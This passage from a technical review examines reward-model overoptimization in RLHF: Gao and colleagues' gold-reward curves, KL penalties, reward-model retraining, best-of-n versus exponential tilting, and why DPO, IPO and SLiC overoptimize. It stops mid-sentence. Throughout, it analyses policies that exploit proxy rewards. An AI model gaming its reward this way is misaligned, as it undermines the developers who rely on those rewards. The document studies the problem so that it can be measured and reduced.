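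The average proxy reward also doesn't fully describe a policy. One policy can average 1 with responses that all score close to 1, and another with an even mix of responses that score 0 and 2. If the reward model overrates the responses it scores at 2, the second policy will have a lower gold reward than the first.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of several strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold rewards from all the runs, with or without a penalty, lay on the same curve when plotted against KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It did not improve the best gold reward available at a given KL, which they call the gold–KL frontier.

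The KL penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL. This is expected, since the penalty favors policies that gain more proxy reward per nat. But the gold reward did not rise with it, so the gap between the two widened. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other PPO experiments.

This cannot hold for every reward model. A commenter on leogao's post pointed out that a proxy trained on enough data would closely match the gold model, so improving the trade-off between proxy reward and KL would also improve it for gold reward. Penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given KL, and one of the authors guessed in reply that the extra steps were the cause, since they might exploit the proxy in some further way. If so, the extra proxy reward would disappear with a good enough reward model.

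The paper warns that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. In the forum discussion, the authors said they were less confident in it than in their other results. They had seen the same behavior in other environments, but some other hyperparameter settings had not produced it. They also based the equivalence on the overlap of the gold curves, and had no data on whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped one with the same KL had learned similar behavior.

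Two later experiments show that either weakening or strengthening the penalty can improve results. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. In one test, they kept the original reward model but replaced the penalty's reference policy with the current policy partway through training, which effectively weakens the penalty. The share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's summaries rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, in a single run of each version. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

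Both results are consistent with the KL penalty acting like early stopping. Weakening the penalty helps a policy that has not reached its peak, and strengthening it helps one that has passed it. But neither comparison holds KL fixed, so they don't show whether a penalty can improve the frontier.

### Retraining the reward model

Another common precaution is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round covers a distance d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

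R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of k rounds over one is therefore βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10, one round gives a gold reward of 0.79, two rounds give 3.56 and four give 6.33. Gao and colleagues infer that retraining reduces losses from unfamiliar responses, which they associate with β, but not losses from noise, which they associate with α.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a distance d from the start. Gao and colleagues base the second assumption on the steady growth of d during training.

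The formula's slope grows without limit near the origin, which causes a further problem. Retraining helps because each round starts again on the steepest part of the curve, so the predicted gain grows indefinitely with the number of rounds, k. With the parabola, the same calculation would have given d(α − βd/k), and the benefit of retraining could never exceed βd². Gao and colleagues expect their prediction to fail once the rounds become too short, but they do not know how short that is. Even for moderate k, the formula predicts no diminishing returns, since the highest attainable gold reward is k times that of a single round.

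Wolf and colleagues found diminishing returns from repeated retraining. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, mainly against 70-million-parameter reward models, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label new responses in each round. Gold reward improved, but most versions gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together over the rounds, but the full score distributions still diverged at high KL in every round.

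The most successful version trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the reference model each time. This improved on the first round for reasons the formula doesn't include. Each restart resets the policy's distance from the reference model to zero, and a reward model trained on more comparisons should have different coefficients. Versions that kept the amount of training data constant also improved substantially over the first round, so more data was not the only reason.

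The version closest to the formula's assumptions continued training the latest policy, and it performed worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy had become less varied and could explore less. The formula assumes rounds short enough to limit the damage, whereas they ran PPO for 6,000 steps in every round, so their experiment doesn't refute it. The experiment does show that a new reward model may not fix a policy that has already overoptimized too much.

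Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model without new labels, by giving more weight to stored comparisons that the current policy was more likely to produce. Across three random seeds, their 1-billion-parameter model's win rate averaged 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with two retrainings. In a single-seed test, retraining after every 100,000 training samples worked better than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000, although according to the formula shorter rounds should work better. They reset the value function at each retraining, so it is inaccurate at first. The formula does not account for this inaccuracy, which they suspect explains the result.

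It is also unclear how much of their improvement came from the reward model. They raised the weights to the power of 0.001, so even a pair of responses that had become e^100 times as likely would receive only about 1.1 times the weight. In their single-seed comparison, changing the reference for the KL penalty already raised the win rate to 67.5%. Retraining with new weights raised it to 68.6%, and doing so a second time raised it to 71.7%.

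### Later policy-gradient experiments

The first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment independently showed the rise and fall under PPO, with open models and a different gold model. Past a KL of about 200 nats, the gold score dropped sharply and became negative. A sudden collapse would fit poorly with the formula's gradual decline. However, Wolf and colleagues fitted no curve, and they averaged random seeds within ranges of KL. The highest ranges contain only the runs that drifted that far. Those runs may not be typical, so the average could fall more abruptly than any single run.

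Ackermann and colleagues also plotted gold score against KL for PPO without fitting a curve. For their largest model (6.9 billion parameters), they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value function with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. They report win rates for this model, which do not test the formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* comes closest to retesting the 2022 curves, but it covers best-of-n and exponential tilting and no policy trained by reinforcement learning.

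Later work supports the proposed cause of the fall more strongly than its exact shape. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted a response as unfamiliar if it contained any token that a model of the reward model's training data classed as impossible at that point. The share of unfamiliar responses grew during reinforcement learning. They then paired each response with one from the initial policy and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher. The two models agreed 75.9% of the time for familiar responses, about as often as on the proxy's test set, and 58.1% of the time for unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

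This fits Gao and colleagues' view that β mostly reflects failures on unfamiliar text. But the policy produced more unfamiliar responses later in training, when it had also been optimized against the proxy for longer. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from optimization itself, since training on the proxy's scores tends to favor responses the proxy overrates.

The evidence for the logarithmic formula comes almost entirely from one setup, with GPT-3 models, InstructGPT prompts and a single gold model. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and say that other settings might produce different trends. They report checking only one other environment, in a footnote that mentions visually similar results on WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which a model answers questions using a web browser.

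## Best-of-n and exponential tilting on the same sampled responses

The gold-reward curves of best-of-n and PPO could differ because the two methods aim at different policies, or because PPO takes an indirect path during training toward a policy much like the one best-of-n produces. Comparing best-of-n with exponential tilting helps separate these explanations, because tilting gives the exact optimum that KL-penalized PPO tries to approximate, without the training. If tilting behaves like best-of-n with the same reward model, PPO's objective is unlikely to be the main source of the difference.

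### Win rate for a given KL divergence

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares methods by win rate, the chance that a response from the optimized policy scores higher than one from the reference policy. This equals the average percentile of the optimized policy's responses among reference responses. For best-of-n, the win rate is n/(n + 1), so ten samples give 91%.

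They then derived the highest win rate that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Since the win rate is an average percentile, this is the KL-penalized problem with the percentile u in place of the reward. The solution is an exponential tilt by percentile, which makes a response's weight proportional to e^(cu). A larger c moves the policy farther from the reference policy. The table uses their formulas to compare best-of-n with this optimum.

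| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.67% | 67.59% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.00% | 80.40% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.91% | 90.95% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.01% | 99.01% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, at just under one percentage point. Khalaf and colleagues found a similarly negligible gap for a variant that draws n from a Poisson distribution.

The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same reward and that each has a negligible probability. Neither assumption seems critical. Beirami and colleagues worked through examples with only a few possible responses, and best-of-n still came close to the optimum.

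A more important limit is that the same reward model selects the responses and determines which ones win. At n = 1,000, the win rate is 99.9% whether the gold reward is rising or falling. The result therefore shows how efficiently best-of-n raises the proxy reward, but not when overoptimization begins.

A policy needs a KL of only 3.6 nats from the reference to beat it 99% of the time on proxy reward, and PPO runs can go far beyond that. The extra KL is not necessarily wasted, because PPO maximizes the average proxy score, which can keep rising after the policy already beats nearly every reference response.

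### How closely the two distributions match

Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), and u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log u). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this to show that best-of-n is the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective, with log u as the reward and τ = 1/(n − 1). This objective differs from that of ordinary reinforcement learning only in using a function of the response's rank as the reward instead of the score itself. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes best-of-n more robust to reward hacking, partly because log u penalizes bad responses much more than it favors the very best ones.

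The two policies are identical if the score is a linear function of log u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, when rewards don't tie, the policies match exactly only in this case. An exact match requires a maximum score, with lower scores becoming exponentially rarer the farther they are below it. There is no reason to expect scores from real reward models to follow that distribution.

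Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Tilting then shifts the whole distribution upward by 1/τ without changing its shape, which gives a KL of 1/(2τ²) nats and an average reward of √(2·KL). At the KL of best-of-10, the average reward is 1.67 with tilting and 1.54 with best-of-n. At the KL of best-of-1,000, the averages are 3.44 and 3.24. Best-of-n gets 92% of the largest possible gain in the first case and 94% in the second.

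*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a policy stays within the KL limit and its average reward is within ε of the tilted policy's, the KL divergence between the two is at most ε/τ. In the normal example, best-of-10 is 0.23 nats from the tilted policy and best-of-1,000 is 0.67 nats from it. The divergence from the reference policy grows faster, from 1.4 to 5.9 nats.

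*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also approximates best-of-n by an exponential tilt, under assumptions it calls strong. In that approximation, τ shrinks roughly as 1/√(log n), so drawing many more samples weakens the equivalent penalty only slightly.

Yang and colleagues also proved that the two methods converge for long responses, assuming that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In their version, the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by response length, goes to zero as responses get longer, but the total divergence could still grow. The number of samples also has to grow exponentially with length, and a learned reward model's score for a whole response need not be a sum over tokens. These theorems make the similarity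 plausible for language models but can't establish it.

### An upper bound on the gain in gold reward

All these results concern the reward the method optimizes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias instead asked how much gold reward a policy can gain from a limited number of comparisons.

Their theoretical model has a fixed stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. A prompt makes a random subset of the stock admissible as answers. The reference policy picks an admissible response without any information about the rewards, while the optimized policy can use the comparisons. Its average gain in gold reward over the reference policy, Δ, satisfies

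Δ ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards (not the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model), and K is the limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is admissible for a given prompt.

The proof has two halves. The half with K finds the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy that raises the average gold reward by Δ. Under the reference policy, the chosen response's gold reward follows the normal distribution, so the smallest change is to shift the whole bell curve upward by Δ, which takes Δ²/(2σ²) nats. A policy limited to K nats can therefore gain at most σ√(2K), however accurate the reward model is.

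The half with M reflects the limited information in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about the rest of the stock, so picking a response from the rest gains nothing on average. At most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible, on average across prompts. Even with a perfect ranking, the policy can only pick the best of these, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of picking a response outside the comparisons.

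For example, let p = 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the second term is 2.6 nats, so the gain can't exceed 2.3σ, and increasing the KL beyond 2.6 nats doesn't raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the second term is 8.7 nats and the limit is 4.2σ, which is less than twice as high with 500 times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come within a constant factor of the bound. They took about √(2M) responses and compared every pair, which reveals the full ranking. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large budgets the gain falls short of the bound by a factor of at most about √2. The same upper bound applies when raters make random errors according to the Bradley–Terry model, and for large budgets a policy can still come equally close to it.

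None of this predicts overoptimization. As K increases past the data term, the bound levels off rather than falling. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy reward always equals its average gold reward, and optimizing the proxy harder never lowers the gold reward. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy has systematic errors, which the theory does not describe.

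### Both methods on one pool of responses

Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula with trained reward models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they fine-tuned proxies from open Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reference policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model. They took 1,000 training prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and formed 300 pairs of responses for each, for a full dataset of 300,000 comparisons.

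To vary M, they changed the number of prompts and kept the number of comparisons per prompt fixed at 300. The smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, therefore covered only two prompts. A larger M means more prompts as well as more labels, and the fits can't separate the two effects.

For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and scored them with the proxy and gold models. They applied best-of-n to these pools with n up to 8,192. For tilting, they treated each pool as the complete reference policy, with every response equally likely, so they could compute the tilted probabilities exactly. The gold reward of the tilted policy is the average of the gold scores weighted by those probabilities. This calculation needs no gradient updates, so it has no training error.

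For each proxy and method, they recorded the highest average gold reward across the settings they tried. They then fitted a + b√(log M) to these peaks, using ten values of M. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the fit explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n, R² | Tilting, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
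| 1.7 billion | Clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The noisy labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them. Formulas linear in M or √M fitted much worse than √(log M). With best-of-n and the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy trained on clean labels, for example, their fit scores were only 0.571 and 0.803, respectively.

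The evidence for the square root is much weaker. For that same proxy, a formula linear in log M had an R² of 0.990 with best-of-n and 0.988 with tilting, and a statistical test found no difference between its fit and that of √(log M). With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, departing from it by at most about 4% of its total rise. With clean labels, the tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies. Peak gold reward clearly grows very slowly with more comparisons, but the data only partly support the exact formula.

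The experiment also departs from the proof's assumptions. The test prompts were new, so the comparisons contained none of the responses in the test pools. Taken literally, the theory would predict no gain, since it assumes that comparisons provide no information about other responses. A neural reward model gains because it generalizes from the responses it has seen to new ones. The theory represents this only through p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts. On the four prompts they examined, gold scores were also not normally distributed and had longer tails on the low side.

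The fits describe only the peak gold reward, which is their main limitation for comparing best-of-n with tilting. Aouad and colleagues found the peak using gold scores on the test prompts, which amounts to stopping each method at the best possible moment. The fits don't show how quickly the gold reward falls afterward, so we can't tell from them whether tilting follows the best-of-n parabola or the slower decline of the PPO formula. Similar R² values also don't mean that the peaks are equally high, because each method has its own a and b.

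The design also guarantees some of the similarity. With n = 8,192, best-of-n returns the response with the highest proxy reward in the pool, and tilting does the same as τ approaches zero. Both methods therefore start from the pool's average gold reward and end at the gold reward of the same response, even if they differ in between.

The pools also limit the range of KL. A policy confined to 8,192 equally likely responses can't have a KL from the reference of more than log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. PPO can move a policy much farther, to responses that would never appear in a pool of this size. The experiment can't show what exact tilting would do at those distances.

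### From the ideal optimum to a trained policy

Within this range, the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning behaves much like best-of-n. This suggests that training is one source of PPO's different curve, but it doesn't prove it, because Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and left that to future work.

Other experiments show more directly that trained policies can miss the optimum. No policy has a higher average proxy reward than the tilted one at the same KL, so exact tilting never needs more KL than best-of-n to reach a given average reward. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment, however, PPO with a KL penalty had a larger KL from the starting model than best-of-n did at the same average reward, so those PPO policies had not reached their own optimum.

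*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for such a shortfall. The network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution, in which case even perfect training would produce a different policy. Or training may fail to find the best policy the network can represent. Only the second reason involves training dynamics, and we cannot tell from a gap in reward which one is responsible.

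Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best-of-8, and their results show that the training method can matter a great deal even when the target stays the same. With unlimited data, training on the winning responses alone would reproduce the best-of-8 distribution exactly, but in practice it barely improved on the reference model. They came much closer to best-of-8 by adding a second loss that also used the worst of the eight responses. They also found that estimated KL did not reflect large changes in response length, which is another reason to be cautious about using KL to compare trained policies.

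Sessa and colleagues also trained policies to imitate best-of-n, and report a better trade-off between reward and KL than with standard reinforcement learning. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found the same advantage more often than not in a controlled-generation task. The tilted policy has the highest possible average reward at a given KL, so no method could have beaten the standard runs on this trade-off if they had reached that policy. The improvements therefore probably come from easier training rather than a better objective. A better trade-off between proxy reward and KL also does not guarantee a higher gold reward.

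The shortfall may not be specific to PPO. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each possible next token and optimizes the same KL-penalized objective. On two common preference datasets, both reached very similar rewards at each KL. Either both came close to the best possible trade-off or both fell short by a similar amount.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave their PPO policies more proxy reward at a given KL but no measurable gain in gold reward. This is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation that attributes the gap between PPO and best-of-n to training. If the penalty brought the policies closer to the tilted policy, and tilting behaves like best-of-n, their gold reward should have risen toward that of best-of-n. The penalized policies may still have been too far from the tilted policy for this to show.

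A direct test would be to train policies with PPO against the same proxies, using several values of τ, and compare each policy's gold reward with that of the tilted policy at the same KL. With the existing pools, this comparison would be possible only up to 9 nats.

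## DPO, IPO and SLiC on a fixed set of comparisons

Direct preference methods learn only from stored comparisons, so the policy can't search for responses that a separate reward model overrates. The policy's quality still rises and then falls, and the fall often begins during the first pass through the data.

### The 2024 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI's TL;DR set. They fine-tuned each model on summaries to get a reference policy, then trained it for one pass over the pairs with each of DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of τ, for a total of 63 runs. They also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints from each run.

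They measured quality by the GPT-4 win rate against the dataset's summaries on 256 held-out posts, with the order of each pair randomized. A win rate near 50% over 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. In runs with a weak penalty, it usually peaked about a quarter of the way through the data, after about 180 updates, and then declined while KL kept growing. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those updates. Training made only one pass over the data, so memorizing repeated pairs does not explain the decline. DPO and SLiC also showed overoptimization in a smaller experiment with Gemma2-2b, an open Google model, and a different dataset of dialogues.

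The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. At the same τ, it reached much higher KL than the larger models, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference to where the gold reward peaked in best-of-n, but that larger reward models helped. In a direct method, the policy also serves as the reward model, so larger models may have done better here because they were better reward models, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of policy size.

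IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same τ and overoptimized less. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, IPO showed little or no decline. This fits Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO's loss does not enforce the KL penalty effectively, but τ does not mean the same thing in every loss.

### Comparing the losses at equal KL

Tang and colleagues compared six losses, including DPO, IPO and SLiC, on a summarization task, with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model as the judge. They trained with many values of τ for 20,000 steps and evaluated the policy every 2,000. As KL increased, the win rates for all six losses rose and then fell, with peaks of similar height at similar KL. The losses differed mainly in their best τ, which was about 1 for IPO and about 10 for most of the others.

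An approximation explains part of this difference. While the policy is close to the reference, ρ is small, and the average loss is roughly

g(0) + g′(0) · τ · E[ρ] + ½ · g″(0) · τ² · E[ρ²]

Here g′(0) and g″(0) are the slope and curvature of the loss at zero, and E is the average over the stored pairs. The slope is negative, so the term with ρ pushes winners above losers. The term with ρ² pulls the policy back toward the reference. The strength of this pull relative to the push is τ|g″(0)/g′(0)|. The ratio |g″(0)/g′(0)| is 1 for IPO and 1/2 for DPO, so DPO needs twice the τ for the same relative pull.

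The measured difference was closer to tenfold, so the shape of the loss farther from zero must also matter. IPO pushes the margin back down once it passes the target, which DPO never does. SLiC has no curvature at zero, so the approximation has no regularizing term for it. SLiC is regularized only by the flat part of its loss, where the gradient is zero.

IPO's advantage in the Pythia experiment may therefore come mostly from a stronger penalty at each τ. The stronger penalty still helps a developer who sets τ too low, but it doesn't mean that IPO gets better results at a given KL.

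A later comparison with more careful tuning also found small differences. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned τ and the learning rate for eight losses, including DPO and IPO but not SLiC. On TL;DR with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reference policy won 35.6% of comparisons with the dataset's summaries. Policies trained with the eight losses won between 87.2% and 92.6%, with DPO at 91.2% and IPO at 91.4%. The 0.2-point difference between DPO and IPO is well within sampling error for 500 test posts.

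Gorbatovski and colleagues found a difference between two families of losses when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general instructions. DPO, IPO and two other pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between winner and loser, scored 19.0% to 21.5% on the ArenaHard benchmark. Four pointwise losses, which raise the winner and lower the loser separately, scored 13.5% to 17.3%. The researchers suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't change their order. These results are for each loss at its best setting, so they don't show how quickly quality falls beyond it.

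### PPO's curve or the best-of-n parabola

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the PPO formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to their win rates and found that it described them accurately. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in KL is a weak baseline. Because KL is d², the quadratic has only d² and d⁴ terms, so it is flat at d = 0, where the PPO and best-of-n formulas rise steeply.

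The best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d, and they report that a quadratic fits about as well as the PPO formula. Their data therefore show that quality rises and then falls as d increases, but not which of the two formulas it follows.

The two curve shapes are hard to tell apart over a limited range. A parabola in d with an added constant can match a PPO curve to within about 4% of the peak gain from 1/16 to 4 times the KL at the peak. If training raises the win rate by 25 points at its best, the curves differ by at most about 1 point, while the win rate at each checkpoint has a standard error of 3 points. Separating them would take more precise measurements or runs that go much farther past the peak.

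Win rates also suit these formulas less well than gold rewards do. Both formulas give 0 at d = 0, but a win rate starts at the reference policy's win rate, so the fit needs a constant that the printed formula lacks. A win rate must also stay between 0% and 100%, and it flattens near those limits. The fitted α and β are therefore not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

### How a policy can go wrong without a reward model to query

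Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to what the stored comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. One rater preferred y₁ to y₂ and another preferred y₂ to y₁. Nobody compared y₃ with anything. If ρ is the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂, the DPO loss for the two comparisons is

−log σ(τρ) − log σ(−τρ)

This loss is lowest at ρ = 0, where y₁ and y₂ are equally likely. It does not include the probability of y₃, so the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimizes it, and so does any other policy that gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability. Rafailov and colleagues count (0, 0, 1) among these policies, which always returns y₃, the response that nobody evaluated. Strictly, (0, 0, 1) is a limiting case because log 0 is undefined, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) reaches exactly the same minimum.

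KL-penalized reinforcement learning would distinguish between these policies. If a reward model scored all three responses equally, exponential tilting would return the reference policy, which gives each response a probability of one third. Moving to (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) would add a KL penalty of 1.08τ without increasing the reward.

The example shows what the loss allows, which may differ from what training produces. At the reference policy, ρ is already 0 and the two comparisons have equal and opposite gradients, so gradient descent on both together would leave the policy unchanged.

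The general argument uses a vector v that lists log(π/π_ref) for every possible prompt and response. Each comparison becomes a row with +1 in the winner's position, −1 in the loser's and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this row by v gives ρ for that comparison. These rows form the comparison matrix Q, and the loss depends on the policy only through Qv.

The null space of Q is the set of vectors u for which Qu = 0. Adding such a u to v changes the policy without changing the loss. This space is enormous because the TL;DR matrix has only about 92,000 rows, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^141 responses of 30 tokens to a single prompt.

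This makes it possible to construct a bad policy with the same loss as a good one:

1. Lower the log-probability of every stored response to a prompt by the same amount. The differences between winners and losers stay the same.
2. Probabilities must sum to 1, so give the freed probability to a response that appears in no comparison. Its column in Q contains only zeros, so this doesn't change the loss either.

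Rafailov and colleagues' formal version assumes that the null space contains a direction made up only of stored responses. The uniform shift in step 1 is such a direction, and it exists for any set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues describe this condition as the harder one to meet and use contradictory preferences to meet it, which is unnecessary. Contradictions are needed, however, for DPO's loss to have a minimum, because without them the loss keeps falling as the margins grow.

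Probability on unseen responses is not bad in itself. Nearly all of the reference policy's probability already lies outside the dataset, because any particular 30-token summary is very unlikely. How the network generalizes from the stored pairs, rather than the pairs alone, determines which unseen responses gain or lose probability. The initial rise in win rate suggests that it generalizes well at first. DPO's theoretical guarantee is weak for the same reason. As *SquareχPO* (2025) notes, the guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy that training might choose.

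A separately trained reward model has the same null space, because its loss also depends only on differences between stored responses, so it too can overrate an unseen response. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty penalizes any shift of probability to unseen responses. Direct methods have no such penalty, and a response that becomes more likely by accident also gets a higher implicit reward.

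### A test on a small tree

To test whether training moves probability to unseen responses, Rafailov and colleagues built a problem small enough to track every response. A recurrent neural network makes three successive choices, each from three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned the network on three of the sequences, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single comparison between two of them.

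All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, and the compared sequences could lose much of their probability. In these runs, the probability became concentrated on a few unseen sequences. The pattern was similar at τ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. DPO's results were noisy, and repeated runs distributed the probability differently, as expected if many policies have nearly the same loss.

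The test uses a single comparison, which is an extreme case. It shows that training can move the model in directions the loss does not constrain, but not how much of the decline in language models comes from this.

Rafailov and colleagues also propose a token-level explanation. A language model's scores for the next token can be read as estimates of how good the finished response will be. The value of a half-written response then combines the estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never follow it in the data. This value is close to an average weighted by the reference policy when τ is large, and close to the maximum when τ is small. With a small τ, one overestimated token can therefore raise the value of everything before it. This would explain why weak penalties do more damage, but Rafailov and colleagues did not test the explanation separately.

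### Why the penalty fades

Near the start of training, the squared term E[ρ²] acts as the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues show that its gradient matches that of the KL divergence when the current policy generates the responses. With stored responses, the two gradients differ more as the policy moves away from its starting point.

They measured the squared term and KL while training on summaries. At large τ, the squared term rose from about 0.03 to 3 as KL rose from about 0.3 to 30. At small τ, where runs drift farthest, the squared term grew quickly and was a poor guide to KL, so the penalty works worst there.

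Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, consider this fading penalty an important reason why offline methods overoptimize more than methods that sample as they train. Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

w = [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] · [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]

If the reference policy generated the stored responses, this weighting converts an average over them into an average over the current policy's responses. In an example with four possible responses, the gradients of the squared term and the true KL divergence pointed in increasingly different directions as τ became small, and eventually in partly opposite ones. Applying the weights kept them closely aligned.

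The weights can become extremely large, so Nguyen and colleagues limit them. They report less overoptimization than with the ordinary losses, especially at small τ. Part of the benefit may come from shrinking weights. If both responses in a pair become e² (about 7.4) times less likely, the pair's weight falls to 0.02 and the pair almost stops affecting training. This would act like early stopping, separately for each pair that the policy has moved away from. Weighting can't add information about responses that nobody compared.

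### Training metrics and quality

The implicit reward's accuracy is how often it ranks the preferred response of a stored pair higher. A developer can measure this without collecting new judgments, but it is not a reliable sign of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared within each model size. The training loss was no more informative.

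This fits the null-space argument. Accuracy and loss depend on the probabilities of responses in the dataset, while the win rate depends on the responses the policy generates. Gao and colleagues suspected that a reward model's validation loss predicts how well it holds up under optimization, but they compared different reward models under the same amount of optimization, whereas checkpoints of a direct method also differ in how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

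Another candidate is the probability of the preferred responses themselves. It often falls during training, along with that of the rejected ones, which looks like a failure because the method is supposed to favor the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues explain why it is to be expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, so these resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio over them is then approximately

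E_π_ref[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The average log-ratio under the reference policy is zero at the start of training and negative after any change to the policy. If a policy moves from 50–50 between two responses to 60–40, the log-ratios are +0.18 and −0.22, so their average is −0.02, even if the response that gained is the better one.

Any improvement therefore comes with some decline in these probabilities, so a decline is not by itself a warning sign. But when Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the square root of this reversed KL, the win rate again rose and then fell, so a large decline can signal overoptimization.

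Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the point at which optimising likelihood becomes harmful. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss close to the original SLiC. They then used a closed reward model to compare these models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models. The best results usually came at intermediate likelihoods of the preferred responses. Neither the highest likelihood nor the widest likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses gave the best model.

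They attribute the middle optimum to diversity. As preferred responses become less likely, the policy's answers become more varied in wording. At first this improves open-ended answers, but eventually the policy starts to favor tokens that people do not want. On two question-answering tests of factual recall, however, models that kept a higher likelihood for preferred responses generally scored better, so the best stopping point depends on the task.

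Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens:

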